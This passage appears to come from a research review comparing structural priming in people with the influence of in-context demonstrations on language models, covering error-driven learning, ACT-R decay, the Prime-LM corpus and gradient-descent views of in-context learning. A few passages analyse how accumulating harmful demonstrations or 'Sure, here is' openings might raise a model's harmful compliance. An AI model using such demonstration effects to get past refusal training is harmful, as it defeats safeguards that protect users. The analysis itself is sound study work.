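| Error (1 − p) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Change (0.1 × error) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probability after the prime | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Odds after divided by odds before | 1.12 | 2.11 |

The rare structure gains nine times as much probability as the common one. Its odds also rise more, by 111% compared with 12%, so having more room to grow doesn't fully explain the difference.

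The same rule produces cumulative priming. A second prime of the rare structure raises its probability from 0.19 to 0.27, a third to 0.34 and a tenth to 0.69. Each prime adds less than the one before because the structure is becoming less surprising. The inverse frequency effect is therefore compatible with cumulative priming.

A rate of 0.1 is close to what immediate priming would require. For a structure that speakers choose half the time, a rate of about 0.13 reproduces the average odds ratio of 1.67 that Mahowald and colleagues found for priming without shared words. But if changes this large lasted, a single conversation would shift a speaker's grammar considerably, and people who hear thousands of sentences a day would have very unstable preferences. So either the lasting change is smaller than the immediate effect, or the rate falls as experience builds up.

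### Activation that fades but never disappears

Hybrid accounts take the first option, combining a quick effect that fades with a slower one that lasts. David Reitter, Frank Keller and Johanna Moore built one in *A computational cognitive model of syntactic priming* (2011), using ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human memory. Hwang explains that the model has two kinds of activation. Each use of a structure adds to its base-level activation, which decays quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without reaching zero, so priming persists and accumulates. Words and meanings in the current sentence also briefly pass activation to the structures associated with them, which can produce the short-lived lexical boost.

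ACT-R's standard formula for base-level activation is:

activation = ln (t₁^−d + t₂^−d + t₃^−d + ...)

Each t is the time since one use of the structure, and d is usually 0.5. A use one second ago contributes 1 to the sum, a use four seconds ago contributes 0.5, and a use 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. The logarithm produces the inverse frequency effect, in which rare structures prime more. If past uses of a rare structure add up to 1, a new contribution of 0.5 raises its activation by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If past uses of a common structure add up to 10, the same contribution raises its activation by only 0.05. A model with no prediction error can therefore produce the inverse frequency effect, so the effect alone cannot establish error-driven learning.

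The formula also roughly predicts how priming persists: a prime's contribution should fall to a third when the time since the prime becomes nine times as long. In Bock and Griffin's second experiment, the longest gap was nine times the shortest. Passive priming was erratic but fell to about a third over that range, while dative priming hardly changed. The results aren't clear evidence for or against this form of decay.

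Hwang tried to separate memory-based accounts from error-driven ones by varying the order of the primes. In a memory-based model such as Reitter and colleagues', recent primes should have more influence than older ones. Hwang argues that in error-driven models only the relative frequency of the structures matters. Kaschak and colleagues' 2006 experiments seemed to support the error-driven account, since it made no difference whether the two datives alternated or came in separate blocks. But people in the alternating group had encountered both structures recently, and every target in the second phase followed a fresh prime, which could have hidden a small effect of order.

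In Hwang's experiments, half the participants completed the 12 active primes first, and the other half started with the 12 passive primes. The table shows the increase in the share of passives, in percentage points.

| Language | Passives last | Actives last |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin (first language) | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| English (second language) | 36.1 | 10.3 |

The difference was significant in English but not in Mandarin. Hwang argues that structures in a less familiar language start with lower base-level activation, so a recent prime adds proportionally more. Speakers who found English difficult might also have reused whatever they had just said, but this cannot fully explain the result, because passives became more common even when the last 12 primes were active.

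Hwang's results are good evidence that recent primes count for more, at least in a second language. They are weaker evidence against error-driven learning, because the simple rule above, which adjusts by a fixed fraction of the error, also depends on order. For example, if a passive starts at 10% and the learner sees 12 passive and 12 active primes, with a learning rate of 0.1, the passive ends at 73% when the passive primes come last and at 21% when they come first. At a rate of 0.01, the two orders end at 19% and 18%, a difference that no experiment of this size could detect. The results more clearly rule out a learner that only counts how often each structure has occurred, because order would not affect it.

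### Doubts from reading experiments

Error-driven learning should affect comprehension as well as speech, since the learner makes its predictions while listening or reading. Some early results seemed to confirm this. In certain American dialects, people say "the dishes need washed" rather than "the dishes need to be washed". *What do we learn when we adapt to reading regional constructions?* describes experiments by Kaschak and Arthur Glenberg in which this construction greatly slowed readers who were unfamiliar with it, but the slowdown disappeared within ten examples.

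*Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension* (2013) claimed more broadly that readers constantly adjust their expectations to match the sentences around them, even for structures they already know. The experiments used temporarily ambiguous sentences such as "The soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the raid". Readers first take "warned" as the main verb, then slow down at "conducted", which shows that the soldiers were the ones being warned. This slowdown shrank as readers saw more of these sentences.

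Caoimhe Harrington Stack, Ariel James and Duane Watson could not reproduce the result. In *A failure to replicate rapid syntactic adaptation in comprehension* (2018), they found no adaptation in their first experiment. They then calculated from the original data that a replication needed twice as many sentences and four times as many participants. They ran a second experiment of that size and again found no adaptation.

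Part of the original effect may have come from practice with the procedure. In these experiments, people press a button to reveal each word, and *Learning or Boredom?* describes how they speed up as they get used to this and perhaps bored by it. Readers can speed up more on difficult sentences than on easy ones, so the gap in reading time can shrink even if their expectations haven't changed. Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen took this into account in *Rapid syntactic adaptation in self-paced reading* (2021). They found some adaptation to the structures themselves, but it was small, and detecting it took many more participants than such experiments usually have.

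Some evidence suggests that comprehension does adapt. Havron (2020) gave French-speaking adults and children aged five and six ambiguous sentences and asked them to choose between two interpretations on a tablet. Both groups favoured the structure that had been more common in the primes, and the effect grew during the experiment. The difficulty is mainly in detecting adaptation from reading times, because a change in expectations alters them by only a few milliseconds and many other factors also affect reading speed.

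Even within speech production, choices and response times can show different priming effects. Segaert, Wheeldon and Hagoort (2016) discuss a pattern in which only passives prime the structures people choose, while actives have the larger effect on how quickly people start to speak. Most production experiments record choices and most comprehension experiments record times, so apparent differences between speaking and understanding may partly come from the measures used. *Comparing structural priming between production and comprehension in choice data* (2023) collected both measures for both activities, using English datives and a task in which people worked through each sentence by choosing between possible continuations. The choices showed priming. Because the two measures can differ, the inverse frequency effect, which is best established for the structures people choose, may not extend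 to how fast they read or speak.

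## Six predictions for the form of demonstrations

If a demonstration affects a language model as a prime affects a speaker, the human findings predict how the demonstration's form will influence the model's response. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) make the comparison in reverse, describing structural priming as a simple kind of in-context learning in which the prime is the demonstration and the task is to produce a sentence with the same structure.

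The six predictions are only about form and don't address whether conduct carries over too. They also go beyond the human evidence, which is about sentence structures such as the two datives. Opening phrases, length and layout may behave differently.

### 1. Transfer

A demonstration's form should recur in the response even when its content is unrelated to the new question. Bock's participants reused the structure of a sentence about a drug deal when they described a man reading to a boy. Similarly, a model that has seen gardening questions answered in numbered lists should be more likely to answer a tax question with a numbered list.

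The best comparison is a prompt with the same gardening answers written as paragraphs. A prompt with no demonstrations differs in too many other ways, such as being shorter and giving the model no example to follow. The prediction fails if lists are equally common after both kinds of demonstration, provided the test is large enough to detect an effect as large as the one seen in people. It also fails if lists carry over only when the topics match.

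### 2. Overlap

Shared words should strengthen the transfer, especially when the demonstration is recent. In people, a shared word can add more to priming than the effect found without one. In a regression by Mahowald and colleagues that adjusts for differences between experiments, priming without shared words had a log odds ratio of about 0.52, and a shared word added another 0.76. Their category of shared words included related words and translations, so the 0.76 is not for exact repetition alone.

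To test this in a model, a researcher needs four conditions. The demonstration either shares words with the new request or doesn't, and it comes either immediately before the request or further back. The first half of the prediction is wrong if shared words make no difference, and the second half is wrong if they help just as much from further back. The test should use a single demonstration, because in people the boost may last longer after several primes.

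### 3. Persistence

The effect of form should persist through intervening text, as dative priming persisted through ten unrelated sentences. The prediction is wrong if the preference for lists disappears once a few neutral sentences separate the demonstrations from the request. Some weakening would not contradict the prediction, since priming without shared words also weakened in several human experiments.

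The intervening text has to be neutral in form as well as in topic, as Bock and Griffin's fillers were. Several paragraphs of ordinary prose are examples of writing without lists, so they could reduce the preference for lists by competing with the demonstrations.

### 4. Accumulation

More demonstrations of the same form should have a larger effect, though they don't all have to add the same amount. On the error-driven account, later ones should add less.

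A flat or falling curve would refute the prediction if the form still had room to become more common. For example, a model might use lists 40% of the time after one list demonstration and 40% after twenty. It would have copied the form, but the extra demonstrations would not have strengthened its preference for it. When a test mixes forms, the researcher also has to vary their order, because recent primes sometimes affect people more than earlier ones.

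### 5. Surprise

An unexpected form should change the model's behaviour more per demonstration than an expected one. Numbered lists are common in recipes and rare in condolence letters, so a list should influence later responses more when the demonstration is a condolence letter than when it is a recipe. As in the comparison of "pass" with "give", the form stays the same and only its surprisal changes. Researchers can compute that surprisal from the model's probabilities, then compare how the two demonstrations affect its response to the same later request.

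The prediction fails if, across many such pairs, the expected lists have at least as much influence as the surprising ones. That wouldn't clearly show that models differ from people, though, because the human evidence is mixed.

The surprise effect is evidence about the cause of priming because error-driven learning predicts it and the standard version of residual activation does not. Under the standard version, as Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) explain in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, the activation left by a structure doesn't depend on how surprising the structure was. Finding the effect would favour error-driven learning but wouldn't establish it, because both processes could operate together and the ACT-R memory model also produces the effect.

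### 6. Correction

The two accounts make different predictions about a demonstration that the user later rejects. Suppose the context contains an answer in list form, then a complaint from the user, then the same answer rewritten as a paragraph. The residual activation account predicts that the list will keep steering the model towards lists, because the model has already processed it. Error-driven learning predicts a shift towards paragraphs, because the prediction error occurs at the correction.

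Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, derives this contrast for sentences that mislead the reader, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first think the man hunted the deer, then have to give up that reading when they reach "ran". Residual activation predicts that the abandoned structure will influence later sentences, especially if the reader was strongly committed to it. Error-driven learning favours the structure that turned out to be right.

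An error-driven learner would also have adjusted towards the list when it first appeared, so a leftover preference for lists can't distinguish error-driven learning from residual activation. Ding suggests a better test for human readers, in which the misleading part of the sentence stays fixed and the surprisal of its resolution varies. The equivalent test for demonstrations keeps the rejected list and varies the surprisal of the correction. If a more surprising correction doesn't produce a larger shift, that counts against error-driven learning. If the rejected list has no influence compared with a context that never contained it, that counts against residual activation.

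People show some of both patterns. In *To err is human; to structurally prime from errors is also human*, speakers heard sentences that began as datives but were corrected partway through, such as "The mechanic is giving the new part ... uh ... is recognizing the new part", and then described pictures. The abandoned datives primed significantly less than datives that contained a hesitation but no correction. But when the prime and the description shared a verb, the abandoned structure still influenced the description.

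### From one demonstration to ten

When the prime and target share no words, the average odds ratio in humans is close to 1.7. A structure that speakers would otherwise choose 30% of the time has odds of 0.43. A prime with an odds ratio of 1.7 raises those odds to 0.73, a probability of about 42%. A behaviour that starts at 1% has odds of 0.0101, and the same prime raises its probability to only about 1.7%.

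If the effects of ten such primes multiplied, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.7¹⁰, or about 202, and the probability would rise from 1% to about 67%. An effect that is barely noticeable with one demonstration could therefore make a rare behaviour the usual one with ten.

But simple multiplication is an assumption that may not hold, for two reasons. The odds ratio of 1.7 compares a prime with the opposite prime, not with no prime at all. If the two primes have equally strong effects, each multiplies the odds by only the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3, relative to no prime. Mahowald and colleagues also excluded experimental conditions in which a structure occurred less than 2% of the time, so applying their average to a behaviour at 1% is an extrapolation.

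Successive demonstrations may also be partly redundant. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat demonstrations as evidence. If each one were equally strong and independent, the log odds would rise in proportion to their number, N, which is the same as multiplying the odds each time. Because models' predictions improve more and more slowly as the context grows, Bigelow and colleagues use a slower curve:

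log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. If α is 0.5, ten demonstrations change the log odds about 3.2 times (√10) as much as one does. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) uses a different flattening curve, in which the log odds rise with the logarithm of N + 1.

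The surprise prediction also conflicts with the idea that each demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor. If unexpected forms have larger effects, the first demonstration of a behaviour with a probability of 1% should multiply its odds by much more than 1.7, and later ones should multiply them by less and less. For example, the simplified error-driven rule from the preceding section, with the rate of 0.13 that fits human priming, would raise the probability from 1% to 14% after one demonstration.

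| How the effect accumulates, starting from 1% | After one demonstration | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each multiplies the odds by 1.7 | 1.7% | 67% |
| Each multiplies the odds by √1.7 | 1.3% | 13% |
| Log odds rise with the square root of N | 1.7% | 5% |
| Log odds rise with the logarithm of N + 1 | 1.7% | 6% |
| Error-driven rule with a rate of 0.13 | 14% | 75% |

All five versions are compatible with the accumulation prediction, but their results after ten demonstrations range from 5% to 75%. The human odds ratio is therefore not enough to predict how many demonstrations it takes to change a rare behaviour in a model, so finding that number requires measuring the whole curve.

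### Where the analogy is weak

A model can reread its context word for word. It computes internal states for each token and, when processing later tokens, retrieves information from those states through a process called attention. Ding notes that the earlier states stay in the context unchanged. People have nothing comparable. When Zhang and colleagues told participants to memorise the structure of a sentence and reuse it after a short task, the participants reproduced it correctly only 80.5% of the time.

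This makes persistence much less informative in models than in people. The demonstrations are still available to a model after ten sentences, so continued influence is expected, and a rapid loss of influence would be more informative.

A language model's weights don't change while it reads, so error-driven learning can't mean quite what it means in Chang and colleagues' network. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) liken a model's use of preceding text to residual activation in people. Others have proposed that the model's ordinary computation imitates weight changes during in-context learning. On that view, a model can behave like an error-driven learner during a conversation even though its weights stay fixed.

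The analogy with structural priming is also weak because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, while English speakers aren't trained to avoid prepositional datives. Developers may also have trained the model against prompts full of harmful demonstrations. The rarity of harmful compliance therefore doesn't guarantee the large effect that a merely uncommon structure might have. Dai and Patel found that the effect of harmless demonstrations on harmful compliance can depend on the stage of training, which has no obvious counterpart in the human experiments.

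Demonstrations also convey what the user wants, which Bock's primes did not. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when people described pictures freely, the prime shifted their choice between "the nun's hat" and "the hat of the nun" by 21.2 percentage points. When they were told to reuse the earlier structure, the difference was 60.9 points. A prompt with demonstrations may be closer to the second task, so a large effect in a model isn't necessarily a large priming effect.

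### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is that the model infers the task. Bigelow and colleagues propose that demonstrations change the probability a model assigns to a hidden concept, such as the kind of character the assistant has. A series of harmful answers would make a harmful character more probable, whatever their form. This explanation also predicts accumulation. It can predict a surprise effect too, because an answer that the usual assistant would almost never give is strong evidence of a different character.

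Varying the form and content of demonstrations separately helps distinguish task inference from priming. If harmful answers still raise harmful compliance in an unfamiliar format, that favours task inference. If harmless answers raise it only when they share the usual format of harmful ones, that favours priming. User corrections also help. A user who rejects a list has shown that lists are unwanted, so a model that only inferred the user's wishes should stop producing them.

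More simply, the model may be copying words. After several answers that begin "Sure, here is", it can repeat what followed the last request without representing any structure. Copying would produce a strong overlap effect but little transfer between texts with different words. Jumelet and colleagues found that specific words strongly influence models' structural predictions, so tests of transfer have to control for them. A test comparable to Bock's, which swapped "to" and "for", would change the opening phrase but keep the layout.

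The last rival explanation is a habit learned in training. If a model already answers most practical questions in numbered lists, a list after ten list demonstrations isn't evidence of copying. Comparing list demonstrations with paragraph demonstrations controls for that preference. It doesn't control for a habit of continuing whatever format a document has used, which could itself be why models copy form. Such a habit should affect layout more than the choice between dative structures, because documents usually keep the same layout but vary their sentence structures freely.

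These explanations are compatible. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task to test whether a model infers hidden structure or copies recent words, and concluded that the model they tested probably did both. Evidence that a model copies words therefore doesn't rule out that it has also inferred a task. To measure how much each contributes, an experiment has to vary the two independently.

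## Do language models reuse sentence structures?

Language models reuse sentence structures, and researchers have shown this with the same datives and passives that psychologists use to test people. The evidence is strongest for the transfer prediction. Shared words and extra primes strengthen the effect, but some shared words that affect models don't affect people. Persistence looks weaker, since dative priming dropped sharply across just three sentences in the most closely examined model.

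Much of this work builds on *Structural Persistence in Language Models*. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on a few sentences with the same structure and measured how its predictions changed. Sinclair, Jumelet and their co-authors instead put the prime in the model's context, where a user would put a demonstration, without changing the model's weights.

### The Prime-LM corpus

The team built Prime-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million pairs of prime and target sentences. A program generated the sentences by filling templates with common words: 119 nouns, 16 verbs that allow either dative, and 48 verbs that can be active or passive. Some of the sentences are odd ("An engine is wrapped by a colonel"), but the templates let the researchers control every word.

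In the core part of the corpus, one dative prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney". Its double-object version is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", and the target is "The professor sent the tea to the band". Prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and the researchers also excluded pairs of words that people readily associate. Articles and prepositions differ too, so a prime with "a" has a target with "the", and a prime with "for" has a target with "to". The dative pairs therefore have no words in common, although passive pairs still share "by".

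Each structure has 1,500 core targets, each paired with ten different primes. Averaging over the ten keeps one unusual prime from determining the result.

### Calculating a priming score

The Prime-LM score compares the probability of one target after two primes that have the same content but different structures:

priming effect = log P(target after the matching prime) − log P(target after the alternative prime)

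A positive score means that the matching prime made the target more probable.

Whole sentences have tiny probabilities, averaging around 10⁻¹⁸ in this corpus. The figures below are invented, but they are about that size.

| Target | Probability after "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" | Probability after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor sent the tea to the band" | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
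| "The professor sent the band the tea" | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

With natural logarithms, the priming effect is ln(3/2), or 0.41, for the prepositional target and ln(2/1), or 0.69, for the double-object target. The odds of a prepositional dative over a double object are 3 to 1 after the prepositional prime and 1 to 1 after the double-object prime, so the odds ratio is 3. Its logarithm, 1.10, is the sum of the two priming effects.

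*Structural Persistence in Language Models* treats each score as directly comparable with the human figures in Mahowald and colleagues' meta-analysis. But experiments on people measure the use of one structure relative to the other, so the sum of the two scores is more comparable with those figures.

The difference matters when a model has a bias. Suppose a double-object prime makes any later dative more probable. The prepositional score might then be −0.3 and the double-object score 1.0. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and don't count it as evidence that a model has matched the structures. Yet the scores add up to 0.7, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2, so the model's preference for prepositional over double-object datives would still be stronger after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one.

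### Results from GPT-2

The researchers tested eleven early models, including five versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the models showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 had positive scores for all four. Larger models did not consistently score higher. One small model trained on dialogue was so biased that a passive prime made active sentences more probable than an active prime did.

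The remaining experiments used the second-largest version, GPT2-large. The matching prime made the target more probable than the alternative prime did in 65% of prepositional pairs, 72% of double-object pairs, 61% of active pairs and 81% of passive pairs. If structure had no influence, these figures should be close to 50%.

Repeating the prime's verb in the target sentence increased priming more than repeating all its nouns, which resembles the lexical boost in people. But for active and double-object sentences, the largest increase came from repeating function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "to" and "was". Bock compared "to" and "for" primes and found no such effect in people.

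To find an upper limit, the researchers also used the target itself as the prime. The scores ranged from 2.5 for actives to 10.1 for double objects. Prepositional datives scored 9.2, which means that the sentence became about 10,000 times as probable. No other kind of shared vocabulary had as large an effect.

Priming also increased when the words were merely related in meaning, as when a prime about an actor breaking a glass preceded a target about an actress wrapping a bottle. Nonsense primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", reduced it. Scores for actives and prepositional datives fell below zero, while those for passives and double objects shrank but stayed positive. People show similar priming from nonsense and ordinary sentences, so GPT2-large seems to rely on a sentence making sense more than people do.

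**Distance.** Each context in this experiment had one prime sentence and three short fillers such as "they should appear". When the prime moved from last to first, its effect on actives and passives remained fairly strong, but its effect on datives dropped drastically. Bock and Griffin found nearly the reverse, with dative priming more persistent. GPT2-large could still retrieve every word of the prime, so losing access to the words doesn't explain the drop.

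The priming effect rose steadily for all four structures as the number of matching primes increased from one to five. However, the researchers compared every context with a single alternative prime. Five short template sentences may make another such sentence more probable whatever its structure, which could account for some of the rise. Comparing five matching primes with five alternative ones would remove this problem. The distance experiment also used a single alternative prime, without fillers, as its comparison, so its trend is more reliable than the size of the effect at any one position.

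GPT2-large might have produced all these results by copying only the order of word types, such as determiner, noun and verb. To test this, the researchers added phrases to some of the nouns, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". Priming weakened in several conditions but remained positive. The model therefore seems to represent some grouping of words into phrases, though the simple, uniform templates probably caused part of the original effect.

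### Which words carry the effect

The Prime-LM score is a sum over the words of the target, so researchers can split it by word to see where priming occurs. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* did this for dative sentences with GPT2-large and several newer models of about 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral.

Priming was more uneven between the two dative structures in the newer models than in GPT2-large. Across all the models, only 26% to 38% of the core sentences showed positive priming for both structures. A high score for one structure usually went with a low score for the other, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. In people, one structure often primes more strongly than the other, but both effects are generally positive.

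Part of this pattern comes from how the scores are calculated. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". If a prepositional prime makes "girl" more probable, it raises the prepositional score and lowers the double-object score by the same amount. These shared words therefore carry no information about whether prime and target match, and their effects cancel when the two scores are added. When Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair counted only the words after the sentences diverge, the correlation for the chat version of Llama-2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

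The sentences diverge at "ball" or "boy". A reader who expected a prepositional dative would already expect a thing there rather than a person. Without shared words, the models showed little sign of this expectation. The most consistent priming came one word later, at "to" in one sentence and the second "the" in the other. The models therefore seemed to identify the structure rather late.

The effect also depended on which word was repeated. A repeated noun became more probable in its own position and changed little else, which looks like simple copying. A repeated verb made the nouns after it more probable, even though those nouns were new. This suggests that the models had connected the verb with a structure, much as Pickering and Branigan proposed for people. Repeating the preposition also strongly increased priming, as the earlier function-word result would suggest.

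### Priming across languages

If a prime is in another language, even its function words usually differ from the target's, so copying is a much less likely explanation for any priming. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) found that a structure in one language made the corresponding structure in another more probable.

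The researchers interpret this as evidence of abstract grammar. It does show that models carry over something more general than particular words. But corresponding structures in two languages often present the participants in the same order, such as giver, gift and recipient. The effect may therefore come partly from these roles, not just from syntax, as it may in people.

### What models write

All these experiments measured the probability a model assigned to sentences the researchers had supplied. When a model generates text, it chooses among a vast number of continuations and may use neither dative form. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) therefore had models finish sentences, as Pickering and Branigan had done with people. They used seven base models (models trained only to predict text) from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 9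 billion parameters.

Each model received the start of a sentence, such as "The student sent the", in one of four contexts:

- **No context:** the model saw only the start of the sentence.
- **Non-dative:** the preceding sentence was not a dative, as in "Roger is lucky."
- **Unrelated:** the preceding sentence was a dative with no connection to the new one, such as a sentence about someone giving a toy to a man.
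- **Coherent:** the preceding sentence was a dative, and the new sentence reused a person from it, as in "The man sent the".

The model then wrote one continuation, and the researchers kept only its first sentence. A small language model classified that sentence as a prepositional dative, a double object or neither. The table gives the average rates across the seven models.

| Context | Prepositional datives | Double objects |
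|---|---|---|
| No context | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Non-dative sentence | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated dative with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated dative with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Coherent dative with the same structure | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model used each dative more often after an unrelated prime with the same structure than after an unrelated prime with the other dative or either context without a dative. The comparison between the two datives is the strictest, because both primes describe someone giving or sending something. Content also had a large effect. A double-object prime raised the rate of prepositional datives from 9.1% with no context to 19.9%, apparently because a model that has just read about one transfer is more likely to mention a recipient in the next sentence, whichever structure it uses. Prepositional primes raised the rate by about 18 points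 over no context, but only 7 of those points depended on the prime's structure.

Structural priming may be at least as strong in models as in people. Of the datives that the models wrote, 86% were prepositional after an unrelated prepositional prime and 69% after an unrelated double-object prime. The odds ratio is about 2.9, compared with Mahowald and colleagues' average of 1.67 for people when prime and target share no content words. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 2.9 combines results from seven models.

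Whether prepositional datives or double objects prime more strongly depends on the measure. Compared with the opposite prime, a matching prime raised the rate of prepositional datives by 7.4 percentage points and that of double objects by 4.7. But double objects started from a much lower rate, so their relative increase was larger (110% versus 37%). The difference between the relative increases was statistically significant, and the difference between the absolute increases was borderline.

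Pucci and colleagues had expected double objects to show the larger effect, as they had in experiments that measured probabilities. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of units. As odds ratios, the increases are about 1.5 for prepositional datives and 2.2 for double objects, so double objects, the rarer structure, again show more priming. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) uses this pattern to test for error-driven learning.

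Coherence raised the rate of double objects after matching primes by 12 points, with a clear increase in every model. For prepositional datives the average increase was 6 points, and it was not reliable in one of the Gemma models. But the coherent sentences always repeated a noun or used a pronoun for continuity, so the researchers could not fully separate coherence from a lexical boost. The comparison also held the prime's structure constant, so it cannot show whether coherence strengthened the effect of structure or just made the models write more datives, as the unrelated primes did.

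When a model reused the prime's structure, it also tended to reuse more of the prime's words. Pucci and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of repetition may reinforce each other. Some of this overlap is automatic, though, because a prepositional dative needs a preposition and the prime already contains one. About 70% of the matching completions were longer than their primes, so the models were not just reproducing the prime's sequence of word types.

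The classifier is the weakest part of the study. When the researchers checked it against hand-labelled completions from three models, it was right 86% to 90% of the time overall but did much worse on datives. Of the completions it labelled as prepositional datives, 72% were correct for Gemma-2-2B, 67% for Phi-2 and only 50% for the smaller EuroLLM.

The hand-labelled completions also only partly supported the main result. Unrelated prepositional primes increased prepositional datives compared with no context in all three models, but the increase was statistically reliable only in Phi-2. Double objects showed no reliable increase. With 100 completions for each combination of model, prime and context, a difference of a few points could easily go undetected. Random labelling errors would also tend to hide differences between primes rather than create them. The agreement among all seven models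 is therefore reasonable evidence of priming, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Chat models in conversation

Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared eight such models from the Llama and Gemma families with their base versions. The study used 707 everyday English conversations in which other researchers had replaced one speaker's later turns with text from a model, so Eberstadt could compare each reply with what the person had said at that point.

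This study covered far more grammar than just datives. Software broke each turn down into grammatical rules, such as one that forms a noun phrase from a determiner and a noun. Eberstadt then checked which rules from a human turn appeared in the reply. All 16 models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from a turn in another conversation. This is weaker evidence of priming than a Prime-LM score, because a reply also shares a topic with the turn it answers, which could explain some of the reuse.

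Replies from every instruction-tuned model overlapped with the preceding turn more than the human reply did, while replies from the base models were at or slightly above the human level. The tuned models' replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns, so the higher overlap doesn't by itself show that instruction tuning makes models copy more structure. A reply that contains more kinds of phrase has more chances to match any turn. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for its base version.

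When researchers test whether a model copies the form of its demonstrations, a long answer may resemble a demonstration just because it contains more material. Comparing the answer with an unrelated demonstration and accounting for the answer's length help to separate copying from chance resemblance.

### People and models on the same sentences

Models and people can show similar priming on average but respond differently to particular sentences. For example, one prime might strongly influence people and barely affect a model, while another does the opposite. The averages would match, but the model would poorly predict how people respond to either prime.

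*Structural priming in humans and large language models* (2026), by Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and colleagues, tested people and models on the same material. According to Pucci and colleagues, the results can differ substantially from item to item, including in the direction of the effect, so a prime that pushes people towards a structure may push a model away from it. In a 2024 talk, *Are Language Models good models of human linguistic behaviour?*, Sinclair had described the same contrast as a difference between behaviour at the "macro" and "micro" levels.

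Models were also worse at predicting human priming when prime and target shared function words. This fits the results from GPT2-large and its successors, where words such as "to" had an influence that they don't have in people. The human findings can therefore suggest how a kind of demonstration will affect models on average, but they are much less reliable for an individual prompt.

Better models won't necessarily close the gap with human readers. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become less useful for explaining how people read. They argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than people can. A sentence that surprises a person may therefore be easy for the model to predict.

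The human results may depend on whether sentences appear alone or in connected text. The 2026 comparison used isolated sentence pairs, and its human data included recordings from electrodes on the scalp. In *Structural Priming in Narrative Contexts*, Guliaeva, Konopka and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 22 people as they read 80 short stories, each with three dative primes and a dative target. In preliminary results, brain activity differed between primed and unprimed targets for prepositional datives but not for double objects. When the researchers looked only at the electrode regions from the earlier study, they found no significant effect. Prompts, like stories, usually contain connected text, so experiments on isolated sentences may be a poor guide to how people and models compare in ordinary use.

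## Does an unexpected example change a model more?

Some language models respond more strongly to an unexpected prime than to an expected one, but the effect is modest and may partly come from how researchers measured it. The effect could help reveal how in-context learning works. Training changes a model more when its predictions are further off. If reading a prompt works similarly, a surprising example should influence the model's output more, even though the weights stay fixed.

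### In-context learning as a weight update

Developers train language models by gradient descent. They measure how wrong the model's predictions are, then move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a model can in principle get the same result just by reading examples.

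Their case was linear regression. Each example pairs an input x with an output y, and the learner predicts y by multiplying x by a matrix of weights, W. With N examples, one step of gradient descent changes W as follows:

change in W = (rate / N) × the sum of (y − Wx)xᵀ over all the examples

The term y − Wx is the prediction error, so badly predicted examples contribute more. The researchers found settings that make a single attention layer produce the predictions W would give after this step. Small networks they trained on regression problems also came to behave almost exactly like gradient descent. But the layer used a simplified form of attention, and the researchers trained the networks only on regression problems.

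Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a similar argument for GPT models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave a more general proof. In a language model, attention gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network with weights of its own. Let a be what attention passes on without the demonstrations, and a + d what it passes on with them. The network first multiplies this input by its weights, W. Without the demonstrations, the result would be the same if W changed by:

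ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, so (W + ΔW)a equals W(a + d). The demonstrations therefore have exactly the same effect as adding ΔW to the weights.

This doesn't show that the change corrects errors. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they note that any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. The required change also depends on the token the model is processing. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to models like Llama and Gemma and finds that the change must be recalculated at every step. So the proof doesn't supply one set of new weights that could replace the demonstrations for every request.

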